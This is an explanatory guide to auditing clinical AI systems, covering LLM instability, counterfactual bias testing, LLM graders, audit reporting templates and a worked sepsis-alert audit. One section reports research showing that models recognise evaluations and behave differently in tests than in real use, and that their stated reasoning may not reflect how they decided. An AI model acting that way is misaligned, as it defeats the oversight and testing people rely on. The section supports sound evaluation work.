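Question format also affects accuracy. When the team removed the answer options from 71 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.5 points for GPT-5.1. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes free text.

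When a model makes a series of decisions about each patient, the results table still needs one row per patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89.9% of 217 treatment decisions right, and it got every treatment decision right for 83 of 100 patients. It got the pathology result, the tumour stage on the MRI scan and all the treatment decisions right for only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on treatment decisions, at 80.6%, but got everything right for 23 patients.

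The figure of 11 patients reflects the difficulty of reading scans more than that of choosing treatments. The best model staged 52% of the tumours correctly, less than the 58% that a program always answering "T3" would have scored. The team had also deliberately included treatment decisions that were difficult for models. Even so, an auditor who looked only at the 89.9% would not have known that the model often misread the scans of patients whose treatment it got right.

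### How often the output changes when nothing else does

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing the input. They compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no actions. The action differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%, a rate they call the instability floor. In an earlier pilot, the agent twice received the same case of a patient whose blood test and ECG showed signs of a heart attack, and it recommended intensive care only once.

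The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The team had given the agent no criteria for the second decision, which may explain part of the difference. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor vendor predicted it.

Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models the team ran on its own computers, but answers from a model it reached over the internet still varied. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the ward, run a sample of cases several times and report the rate of disagreement for each action. For the discharge summaries, the hospital could generate five drafts for each of 100 stays and count the required facts that appear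 in some drafts but not others.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Auditors can compare a language model's results between patient groups, as they would for the sepsis alert, but real patients in two groups also differ in their illnesses. Because the model's input is text, the auditor can instead submit the same case twice and change only the description of the patient, so that each case serves as its own control.

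In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of this kind in Nature Medicine. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and no further tests more often for patients with low incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that recommendations for mental health assessments were inflated six- to sevenfold for some LGBTQIA+ groups. The main patterns appeared in all nine models and remained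 after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

Omar's team found that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. Not every difference is a bias, though, so clinicians should decide beforehand which ones they would accept.

| Detail changed | Decision | Could a difference be justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, income or insurance | Urgency, scans, pain relief | No, if symptoms and history are the same |
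| Sexual orientation | Mental health assessment | No, unless the case includes signs of distress |
| Sex | Pregnancy test before a scan | Yes, if the patient could be pregnant |
| Housing | Discharge plan | Yes, if recovery needs a clean room or a refrigerator for medicines |
| Need for an interpreter | Booking an interpreter | Yes, but urgency should stay the same |
| Recent hospital stay for the same complaint | Urgency | Possibly, because it may point to a complication |

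FairMedAgent, the test software that Bellibatlu and colleagues released, includes a list of this kind. For each pairing of a patient characteristic with a decision, the list specifies in advance which direction of difference is clinically defensible.

The direction of a change also matters. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They added one phrase to each case, such as "uninsured", and told the models to ignore such details. They counted changes to a less urgent triage level separately from changes to a more urgent one, because the first can delay care for a sick child and the second uses up staff time. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer in 16.0% of comparisons, and further training on triage cases reduced this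 to 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

That study compared each altered case with a version that had no added phrase, so extra text of any kind may have caused some of the changes. FairMedAgent controls for this by adding an irrelevant detail instead of the patient characteristic, which serves the same purpose as the skin-coloured dots in the ink test.

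### Why a flip rate can hide a bias

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the identity changes. Some of these flips would have happened anyway. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the relation:

Expected flip rate = average of the two versions' own instability floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs when it reads that a patient is White and in 40% when it reads that the same patient is Black. Two runs of the White version differ 50% of the time, and two runs of the Black version differ 48% of the time. The expected flip rate between the two versions is the average of these figures, 49%, plus the square of the ten-point difference, 0.1² or 1%. The total is 50%, the same as the floor for the White version, even though the model recommends opioids less often for Black patients.

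The auditor can find this bias by counting the flips in each direction. If the auditor runs 400 such cases once per version, about 200 pairs will differ. In about 120 of them only the White patient gets the opioid, and in about 80 only the Black patient does. McNemar's test, which checks whether the flips are evenly split, gives a p-value of about 0.006. The test can miss a bias that favours one group in some types of case and the other group in others, so auditors should also examine each type separately.

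Omar's team re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that overall rates can stay the same while individual answers change. This doesn't undermine Omar's main findings, because random changes would not consistently favour scans for rich patients.

### A later test that found no difference

Young and Matthews found no bias in pain treatment that remained significant after correction across their full panel. Their larger study compared seven descriptions of each patient, by race and sex, with a White man on the same case, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain,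 because their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Some runs included explicit labels for race and sex, while others used only a name, with two names for each group. An explicit label may make a model more careful than it would be with an ordinary record, where a name is often the only clue. With only one name per group, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model was reacting to the group or to that particular name.

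The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Young and Matthews varied race and sex in cases about pain, whereas several of the clearest differences in Omar's study involved income, housing or sexual orientation. Young and Matthews also cite an emergency triage audit that found harmful changes when a case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not race, language or insurance. A hospital that varies only race and sex could therefore miss the patients most at risk. It also can't assume that a newer model with a different prompt would do as well, because Young and Matthews used a single prompt for the pain cases, on models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

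### Confidence and abstention

Unlike a risk score, a language model's text usually comes without a probability, so the auditor can prompt the model for a confidence level with each answer and then draw the same calibration plot as for the sepsis alert. If the model gives 90% confidence for 200 answers and 150 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The auditor must request confidence in something specific, such as a diagnosis, because a summary can contain both correct and incorrect sentences.

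Another measure is the agreement between repeated answers. If eight of ten runs give the same diagnosis, the auditor treats the confidence as 80% and checks whether about 80% of such diagnoses are correct. For free text, somebody has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement is also uninformative for a model that never varies. At zero temperature, three of the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested always gave the same answer when a question was repeated, so this method would assign them 100% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones.

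The third approach is to let the model abstain. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. When it can abstain, it answers 800 of them and gets 760 right, so its accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. It avoids 110 wrong answers but also withholds 90 correct ones. An audit should report both the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers, since a vendor could raise accuracy by making the model abstain more often.

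Auditors can test abstention by removing the information an answer depends on. A model that still names a discharge dose after the auditor has deleted every mention of the drug is guessing. Auditors should also compare abstention rates between patient groups. A model that often declines to summarise the stays of patients who needed an interpreter may make few errors for them but give their doctors little help.

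### Grading by physicians and by other models

Physicians can't read every draft, so many audits use a second language model as the grader. The grader is a diagnostic test for errors instead of disease, and auditors can measure its sensitivity and specificity against physicians' judgments.

Wang and colleagues compared four graders with physicians twice, first on 548 judgments and then on 1,013 more. Each judgment was about whether an answer met one requirement or contained one error. The second set came from 54 answers by nine models. The table gives the percentage agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa adjusts for chance: 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

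| Grader | 548 judgments | 1,013 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% (0.55) | 77.6% (0.55) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% (0.61) | 70.5% (0.39) |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2% (0.47) | 76.9% (0.54) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% (0.58) | 77.8% (0.54) |

The best grader on the first set was the worst on the second, so a hospital shouldn't rely on agreement figures from somebody else's cases. The second set covered only six cases, so that grader's interval is wide, from 66.2% to 77.7%.

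GPT-OSS-120B was also the main grader for the published scores. In the second set, it identified only 51.8% of the points that physicians had marked as present and rejected 85.8% of the others. A score is too low when the grader misses a requirement that the answer met, and too high when it misses an error. These mistakes may partly cancel in the total, but the share of answers with major errors, including GPT-5.1's 14.6%, could be much too high or much too low.

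A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A grader flags 60% of unsafe discharge summaries and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 summaries, 80 are unsafe. The grader flags 48 of these and 92 safe ones, and so reports that 14% are unsafe instead of 8%. If the auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the correct share follows:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08

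To estimate those two figures, physicians must grade a random sample that includes summaries the grader passed, without seeing the grader's marks. Two physicians should grade some of the same texts independently. If they agree only 80% of the time, a grader that agrees with them 78% of the time is doing about as well as can be expected. The auditors should calculate separate figures for omissions, minor errors and serious errors, and for each patient group, because a grader that is stricter about one group's summaries would create a gap in the results that the writing model didn't cause. In identity-change tests, the grader shouldn't see the patient's identity unless the answer can't be judged without it.

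Mondal and Bhardwaj warn of circularity when one language model judges another. In *NPCBench*, the main grader was one of the 30 models under test and was made by OpenAI, which also made the top-scoring model, GPT-5.1. That doesn't prove favouritism, but a hospital can avoid the suspicion by choosing a grader from a different developer than the models it is testing.

### Two proposals for predictive and generative systems

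Two proposals from 2026 try to cover risk scores and language models together. Vashisht sets out five disclosures for every system, six minimum requirements for conventional clinical models, and six for language models, including those that retrieve documents. Liu, Chen and Ko divide each service into three parts: what it can do, what users need in order to understand and check its output, and how the output enters clinical work. For each part, they list separate controls for predictive and generative systems.

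| | Common to both | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Intended use, version, monitoring | Outcome and time horizon, threshold, calibration | Allowed and forbidden tasks, prompt version, conditions for refusal |
| How users check it | Limits of the output | Missing data, uncertainty, attribution methods such as SHAP | Sources and dates, with retrieved text marked as such |
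| How staff use it | Human review, record of actions | Timing of alerts, right to override | Draft label, doctor's confirmation, limits on writing to the record |

Liu, Chen and Ko illustrate the controls with two dialysis services at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan. The predictive service estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient's systolic blood pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within the next hour. At a threshold of 0.355, its sensitivity and specificity in testing were both 85.8%. The dashboard rescales the scores so that this threshold appears as 0.50. That gives staff a simple boundary, but a doctor could easily mistake the displayed number for a 50% risk. An auditor should therefore check the calibration of both the displayed score and the model's original score.

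The generative service has supported doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024. Its controls include keeping the source information and requiring a clinician to confirm any text before it enters the record. Liu, Chen and Ko say the service has had no prospective clinical validation and don't claim that the hospital has put every control in place.

The proposal from Liu, Chen and Ko better covers what happens after the output appears, which a vendor's test results can't show. However, it lists calibration and external validation only under predictive systems. A hospital can also check a language model's confidence and test the model on the hospital's own patients, so neither item needs to be specific to one type of model. The audits do differ in how auditors obtain the outcome column and in the extra tests language models need for invented facts, retrieved sources and unstable answers. Neither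 proposal comes with evidence that two auditors who followed it would reach the same verdict.

### Written explanations and recognition of tests

A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that a model's stated reasons can't serve as evidence that it followed a required procedure. If a model's summary recommends a change of drug because of a kidney test, the auditor can check whether the test is in the record, then change the result and see whether the recommendation changes.

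Advanced models also often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests suggest several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models may therefore behave differently in tests than in use, and not always better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of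 the test shifted the results in opposite directions.

These were tests of agent safety, and clinical models may behave differently. A hospital can still reduce the risk by using real cases in their usual format and leaving the purpose of the audit out of the prompt. It can also run the model silently on current patients and compare those results with those from the formal test.

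## Writing the audit report

An audit report is a record that someone who took no part in the audit can check. Its figures often appear in other documents about the same system, but those documents have different authors and purposes.

| Document | What it covers | Usual author | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How a dataset came about and who is in it | Whoever collected the data | Developers, auditors |
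| Model card | A model's purpose, training data, performance and limits | Developer | Buyers, users |
| Research paper | The methods and results of one study | Researchers | Other researchers, journal reviewers |
| Audit report | What an examiner tested, on which cases, and what they found | Auditor | Hospital committees, clinicians, the developer |

*AID-RT*, which proposes a model card for radiotherapy, traces datasheets to Microsoft and model cards to Google, both in 2018. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for a developer, someone who understands the technology's effects on society, and a project organiser to fill in a card, but does not list an outside examiner.

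Research papers follow reporting guidelines, which list what authors must disclose but don't set a standard for how well a model must perform. Liu and colleagues note that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, the guidelines for trial protocols and trial reports, require an analysis of the AI system's errors.

### What the main templates ask for

From January 2025, US certification rules required vendors of health record software to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. The government finalised the repeal of this requirement in October 2026, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), but the list is still a useful starting point for a contract. The table follows *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health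 information technology.

| Group | Source attributes | Could the vendor mark them unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developer's name and contact details; funding; what the output is; type of output | No |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use; patients; users; role in decisions | No |
| Cautions (2) | Uses to avoid; known risks and limits | No |
| Development (4) | Who was in the training data; demographic and health variables used as inputs; how representative the data are; relevance to the intended setting | No |
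| Fairness process (2) | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed bias | No |
| External validation (4) | Data source and setting; who did the testing; how representative the data were; process | Yes, all four |
| Performance (5) | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; the same on data from elsewhere; studies of patient outcomes | Yes, the last three |
| Maintenance (4) | How the developer monitors validity and fairness; validity and fairness on local data | Yes, the two on local data |
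| Updates (2) | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | Guidance inconsistent |

At least nine attributes, the ones a hospital most needs, were therefore optional in practice. A vendor could comply without testing its tool on patients from outside the training source. It also didn't have to fill in the fields for tools its customers had built or bought elsewhere.

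The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) designed its draft model card to cover these attributes. The card also includes a clinical risk level, the names of any general-purpose models inside the product, and three sets of results, for usefulness, fairness and safety. Each result comes with its goal, an interpretation, the type of test and a description of the test data. A vendor or a hospital's own development team completes the card, and CHAI says the card does not replace an independent evaluation.

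TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. Its counterpart for language models, TRIPOD-LLM (2025), has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and researchers use the ones that suit their study design and task. It covers details that a risk score doesn't have, such as the prompts and the settings used to generate text.

| Item | 31 attributes | CHAI card | TRIPOD+AI |
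|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance by patient group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Numbers of patients with and without the outcome | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of the testers | Names the external tester, if any | Names the external tester, if any | Funding and conflicts of interest |
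| Smallest gap between groups that the test could detect | No | No | No, only a justification of the sample size |
| Failed or abandoned tests | Only as known risks | Only as known risks | Only as limitations |

An audit report needs every item in this table. The last two matter most when the result is favourable, because without them a reader can't tell a system that passed all ten of its tests from one that passed ten of fifteen.

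### What manufacturers publish

Public documents about marketed devices often lack even the basic items. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices and found that 46.7% gave no study design, 53.3% gave no sample size and 81.6% did not give the number of study sites. Only 4.5% described the patients' demographics. Manufacturers had not put their test data online for 88.6% of the devices.

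Newer summaries are somewhat better. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% had summaries that reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. But fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Evidence that patients benefit is rarer still. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025, three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

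Outsiders can't easily do the same count in Europe. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* had to rely on vendors' answers and marketing material, because detailed information about products with the European CE mark is not public. The European Commission's planned device register, Eudamed, was not yet filled.

A vendor may have measured more than it published, so a hospital should ask for any figures missing from the public summary.

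### A report on the sepsis alert

The hypothetical hospital could report its main findings in one table. It set its pass mark before testing, and its only main comparison between groups was by insurance.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Sepsis alert, version 2.1, threshold 10% |
| Auditor | Hospital quality team, which had no part in buying the alert; the vendor did not see the test cases |
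| Intended use | Adults on general wards; a nurse checks every flagged patient |
| Pass mark | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity at 55% or above, overall and in each insurance group |
| Cases | 10,000 admissions in one year, 600 with sepsis |
| Outcome label | Discharge codes; clinicians reviewed 500 unflagged charts and found 13 sepsis cases, as expected |
| Counts | 360 true alerts, 640 false alerts, 240 missed cases, 8,760 correctly not flagged |
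| Accuracy | Sensitivity 60% (56–64%); positive predictive value 36% (33–39%) |
| Calibration | 600 cases against 900 predicted, ratio 0.67 (0.62–0.72); plot attached |
| Net benefit | 0.029 at the 10% threshold; checking nobody gives 0 and checking everyone −0.044 |
| Insurance groups | A: 300 of 480 found, 62.5% (58–67%). B: 60 of 120 found, 50% (41–59%). Gap 12.5 points (2.6–22.4); minimum detectable gap 14 points |
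| Failed test | With blood results deleted, sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% |
| Unresolved | Patients who needed an interpreter: 9 of 15 cases found, too few to judge |
| Not tested | Children's ward; other hospitals |
| Changes to the plan | None |
| Result | Pass mark met overall and in group A, not met in group B |

The same fields work for other systems. For the discharge summaries, the auditor would count how many required facts were included and how many statements the record supports. The auditor would also enter the prompt and settings in the system field.

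Liu and colleagues recommend attaching the ranked list of risks, the datasets, the plans for reducing risk and the final decisions to the report. They also recommend recording any lesson that applies beyond the audited system, and telling clinicians about findings that affect care. For example, a nurse who uses the sepsis alert should know that it misses more cases when blood results are not back yet.

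### Misleading and proper wording

Somebody who wanted the alert to look good could describe the same results without stating a false number.

| Misleading | Proper |
|---|---|
| The alert is 91.2% accurate. | The alert found 360 of 600 sepsis cases. A system that never raised an alert would be 94% accurate. |
| After correction for ten comparisons, insurance made no significant difference. | The alert found 62.5% of cases in group A and 50% in group B (p = 0.012). Insurance was the only main comparison in the plan. |
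| Predicted and observed cases had the same ratio in both insurance groups. | Among flagged patients with an average predicted risk of 45%, 37.5% of group A and 30% of group B had sepsis. |
| Missing blood results reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. | With blood results missing, the alert missed 60 more patients with sepsis. |

The last row assumes that the number of false alerts stayed the same, so accuracy falls by only 60 patients in 10,000.

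In CHAI's own example, the company Aidoc filled in the card for real software that flags suspected bleeding in the skull on CT scans. In a test on 220 scans from five US sites, the software had a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%. These percentages correspond to four missed bleeds out of 104 and six false alarms among the other 116 scans. Under fairness, the card reports no statistically significant interaction between performance and age, gender or location.

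With only four missed bleeds, the test could hardly have found a difference in sensitivity between women and men. If half of the 104 patients with bleeds were women, and all four missed patients were women, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would still give a p-value of about 0.12. With groups of that size, the minimum detectable gap in sensitivity is about 11 percentage points. The card also lists "None" under known biases, although the company had no data on the patients' race. The safety column reports how fast the software sends notifications, measured only on the bleeds it found, so it doesn't help readers judge the danger of the four it missed.

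To Aidoc's credit, the card includes confidence intervals and states that race data were unavailable. CHAI says the example is still under review and is not an endorsement. A proper entry would give the missed bleeds for each sex, state the smallest detectable gap and list race as not tested.

### Machine-readable reports

A hospital with fifty AI products can't compare fifty PDFs by hand. If reports used the same machine-readable fields, software could find every system whose version had changed since its audit, or add up group B's counts from several hospitals that use the same alert.

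The formats are at an early stage. HL7 develops FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. Its draft *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025) defines a machine-readable model card but has a maturity level of 0. CHAI offers a template and schema through its public registry, which still lists its *Applied Model Card* as a draft.

*SMART* goes further by describing the patients in standard codes. Its example card is for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease in adults aged 40 or older, and it identifies the disease by its code in OMOP, a common format for health data. A hospital that stores its records in this format could use the code to select matching patients for a local test. Two hospitals working from a description in words might select different patients.

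An audit report would need extra fields for each group's two-by-two table, the minimum detectable gap and the status of every planned test. Software can check that each field is filled in, but someone still has to check that the entries are true, because "None" under known biases would pass an automatic check even if it were false.

### Publication and trade secrets

Vendors have legitimate secrets, and an audit report can leave them out. Aidoc withholds from its card the names of the institutions that supplied its data and the exact size of its training sets, and ONC never required vendors to publish code or model parameters. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold counts, though, because nobody could rebuild the sepsis alert from knowing that it missed 60 of group B's 120 cases. A vendor may still object because the figures would hurt sales, so the hospital should secure the right to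 publish them before it signs the contract.

Patient privacy is a better reason for caution about publishing. Some groups in the Stanford audit had fewer than ten patients, and readers might recognise someone in a group that small. A hospital could merge the smallest groups in the public version, state that it has done so, and give the full counts to its own committee and the regulator. It should also leave the test cases out of the public version, because the vendor could tune the next release to them.

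### Who reads these documents

There is little evidence about who reads information on clinical models. When ONC proposed dropping the source attributes, it wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. ONC had once estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said that the expected benefits were not appearing.

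This is weaker than it sounds because hospitals had had access to the attributes for less than a year, and ONC didn't cite how many people had opened them. The developers also had an interest in the answer, since they bore the cost of compliance.

The opposing evidence is no stronger. The health IT industry group WEDI told ONC that physicians had found the decision-support requirement valuable. The Minnesota Department of Health argued that model cards help providers vet products. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), and some said the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. None of this evidence measures how often a committee read a card or changed its mind because of one. The Stanford audit comes closest, but its ten decision-makers only said what they would do.

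Clinicians and committees probably need different documents. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European network, reports that clinicians lack time, training and relevant information from manufacturers, and that they need a standard document like the leaflet in a medicine packet. For the sepsis alert, a ward might get half a page explaining what the alert is for, that it misses four in ten cases, that it does worse without blood results, and whom to call about a problem. The committee would get the full table and its attachments. The hospital could also log who opens each version and record in the committee's minutes which figures affected the decision. These records would be better evidence than either side had in the dispute over the source attributes.

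## Deciding what to do with the findings and when to audit again

In the audit, the hypothetical sepsis alert met the hospital's pass mark overall and in group A but not in group B, where it found 60 of 120 cases. The pass mark was a 95% interval for sensitivity that starts at 55% or above. The hospital must now decide whether to keep using the alert.

The hospital set the mark before testing, so nobody can lower it to fit the result. According to *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international group of device regulators, acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The 55% mark is quantitative and allows for chance. To show that it is also clinically meaningful, the hospital has to write down why it chose 55%.

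### Comparison with current care

An alert can fail a pass mark and still leave patients better off than they would be without it. Suppose the nurses' existing checklist finds 300 of the 600 sepsis cases, including 54 of the 120 in group B, and causes 500 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 50% overall and 45% in group B. The alert's sensitivity is slightly higher even in group B, where it failed. At the 10% threshold, the alert's net benefit is 0.029, compared with 0.024 for the checklist. If both find the same 270 cases, using them together would find 390.

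Few hospitals have such figures for their own staff. Liu and colleagues note that routine monitoring of human accuracy is rare outside national screening programmes, such as the UK's for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease. The audit may therefore have to measure current care as well.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose judging a system by how much it changes what its users can achieve. The baseline can be the same users before they had the system, or users working without it now. The second baseline is safer if staffing or patients have changed since the system was introduced.

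### Could every system have the same pass mark?

Fixed limits would let buyers compare products directly. They would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator could act on a missed limit without arguing about the hospital's reasons, and a hospital couldn't choose a lenient limit to suit a product it had already bought.

The main objection is that the same number means different things in different places. A rule requiring a positive predictive value of at least 30% would pass the sepsis alert at the first hospital (36%) but fail it at the second (15%), where sepsis is rarer. A sensitivity of 60% is an improvement where nurses find half of all cases, but worse than current care where they find 70%. The harm from errors also differs, since missing a case of sepsis can kill a patient, while failing to predict a missed appointment wastes a slot.

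A protocol could set a rule instead of a fixed minimum. For example, it could require that the system have a higher net benefit than current care at a threshold chosen in advance, and that it leave no named patient group worse off than without it. This rule would work for both risk scores and image classifiers. But a hospital with poor current care could approve a poor system, so fixed minimums still make sense for products that do the same job in similar settings, such as software that detects bleeding in the skull on emergency CT scans.

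### What hospitals and developers can change

| Option | Who can do it | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Use as planned | Hospital | Accept the result in group B |
| Restricted use | Hospital; the developer can also narrow the intended use | Show no score until blood results are back |
| Added human review | Hospital | Keep the nurses' checklist for every patient |
| Recalibration or a new threshold | Developer, or the hospital if the product allows it | Correct the risks that are too high, or alert at a lower score |
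| Retraining | Developer, or the hospital if the product allows it | Add more cases like those missed in group B |
| Withdrawal | Hospital or developer | Return to the checklist alone |

Restricting use works only if staff can identify the affected patients before the system runs. Software can easily detect a missing blood result, but nobody may know that a hip is deformed until after the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding a group could legitimise a two-tier health system. In this example, excluding group B would leave its patients with a checklist that finds fewer cases.

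Withdrawing a model also has risks. If the nurses stopped using the checklist when the hospital introduced the alert, switching the alert off suddenly would leave patients with neither. The invented hospital could reasonably keep the alert on adult wards, run the checklist alongside it, hide its scores while blood results are missing, and ask the developer to retrain the model.

### Recalibration, a new threshold and retraining

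Recalibration changes the displayed risks without changing the order of patients. The risks this alert displays are too high, and the correction from the two-score example turns a displayed 10% into about 6%. If the threshold stayed at 10%, the recalibrated alert would fire only for patients whose old score was about 16% or more. That fits the hospital's original decision to act at a real risk of 10%, but the alert would find fewer cases than before. To keep flagging the same patients, the hospital would need to lower the threshold to about 6%.

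A new threshold exchanges missed cases for false alarms. Suppose the hospital keeps the original scores and lowers the threshold from 10% to 7%.

| | Threshold 10% | Threshold 7% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Sepsis cases found | 360 | 408 | +48 |
| False alarms | 640 | 1,592 | +952 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 240 | 192 | −48 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
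| Specificity | 93.2% | 83.1% | −10.1 points |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 20.4% | −15.6 points |

Each extra case found brings about 20 extra false alarms, but the hospital had said it would accept only nine. At the hospital's ratio of nine to one, net benefit falls from 0.029 to 0.023. However, if a check takes ten minutes, each extra case takes about three and a half hours of nursing time, which many clinicians would consider well worth it. If this hospital agrees, its original ratio was wrong, and it should change the ratio openly and recalculate the net benefit of every option. It should also confirm the new 7% threshold on later admissions, because it chose that threshold after seeing these results.

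Retraining can improve the ranking itself. Liu and colleagues suggest adding more varied cases, giving more weight to the kinds of case the model gets wrong, or simulating such cases when real ones are scarce. Retraining produces a different model, so the old audit no longer applies. The new audit should repeat every measure, because a correction can improve one measure and worsen another, as in *KAISEN*.

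### Separate thresholds for patient groups

The hospital could lower the threshold to 7% for group B only. Suppose this finds 12 more cases, raising group B's sensitivity to 60% (72 of 120) and shrinking the gap with group A from 12.5 points to 2.5. Suppose it also produces 188 more false alarms, raising group B's false-positive rate from 7.4% to 17.4%, compared with 6.6% in group A. Group B would still miss the pass mark, because the lower end of its interval is only about 51%.

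Supporters of separate thresholds for different groups argue that a single threshold keeps a known disadvantage in place. Liu and colleagues say that justice may require measures to compensate groups for which a system works less well. Opponents object that two patients with the same score would get different care because of their group.

Calibration matters when deciding whether to use a lower threshold for group B. In this example, among patients who scored between 7% and 10%, 6% of group B and 4.5% of group A had sepsis. Patients in group B are at higher risk than patients in group A with the same score, so a lower threshold for group B can be a way of treating equal risks equally. If patients with the same score had the same risk in both groups, a lower threshold for group B would lead nurses to check some of its patients while skipping patients in group A at higher risk.

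US law prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A threshold based on race could count as discrimination, but a hospital that knowingly leaves a harmful gap in place may also be accused of it. The law does not list insurance type, although it often overlaps with race and disability. Retraining avoids this problem if the new model works well for both groups at one threshold.

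### What should trigger a new audit

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | New version, threshold or prompt | Old and new versions on the same recent cases |
| New site or equipment | Second hospital, new scanner | Core measures and calibration on local cases |
| Change in patients or coding | New cancer ward, new discharge codes | Check of outcome labels, then calibration |
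| Incident | Death after a missed case, or a near miss | Review of errors, then the ranked list of risks |
| Elapsed time | One year since the last audit | The full audit |

After an update, the auditors should look at which patients' results changed as well as the totals. If the new version finds 40 cases that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one found, sensitivity is unchanged, but the 40 newly missed patients could all come from group B.

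Near misses count as incidents even if a nurse caught the error in time. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting them because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

The time limit is meant to catch slow changes that nobody noticed, like those behind the ten-year decline of an Epic sepsis algorithm. One year suits the invented hospital because it takes that long to collect 120 sepsis cases in group B.

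### Drift monitoring and delayed outcomes

A model can become less accurate when the patients, the data or the link between the data and the disease changes over time. The American Hospital Association lists this change, called drift, among the problems that existing device rules do not yet fully address.

A hospital can monitor inputs and outputs immediately. For the sepsis alert, it could track the share of missing lactate results, the average score and the share of admissions flagged, which is normally 10%. A sudden jump in flagged admissions to 15% needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that the alert has become less accurate, because the hospital may have more patients with sepsis.

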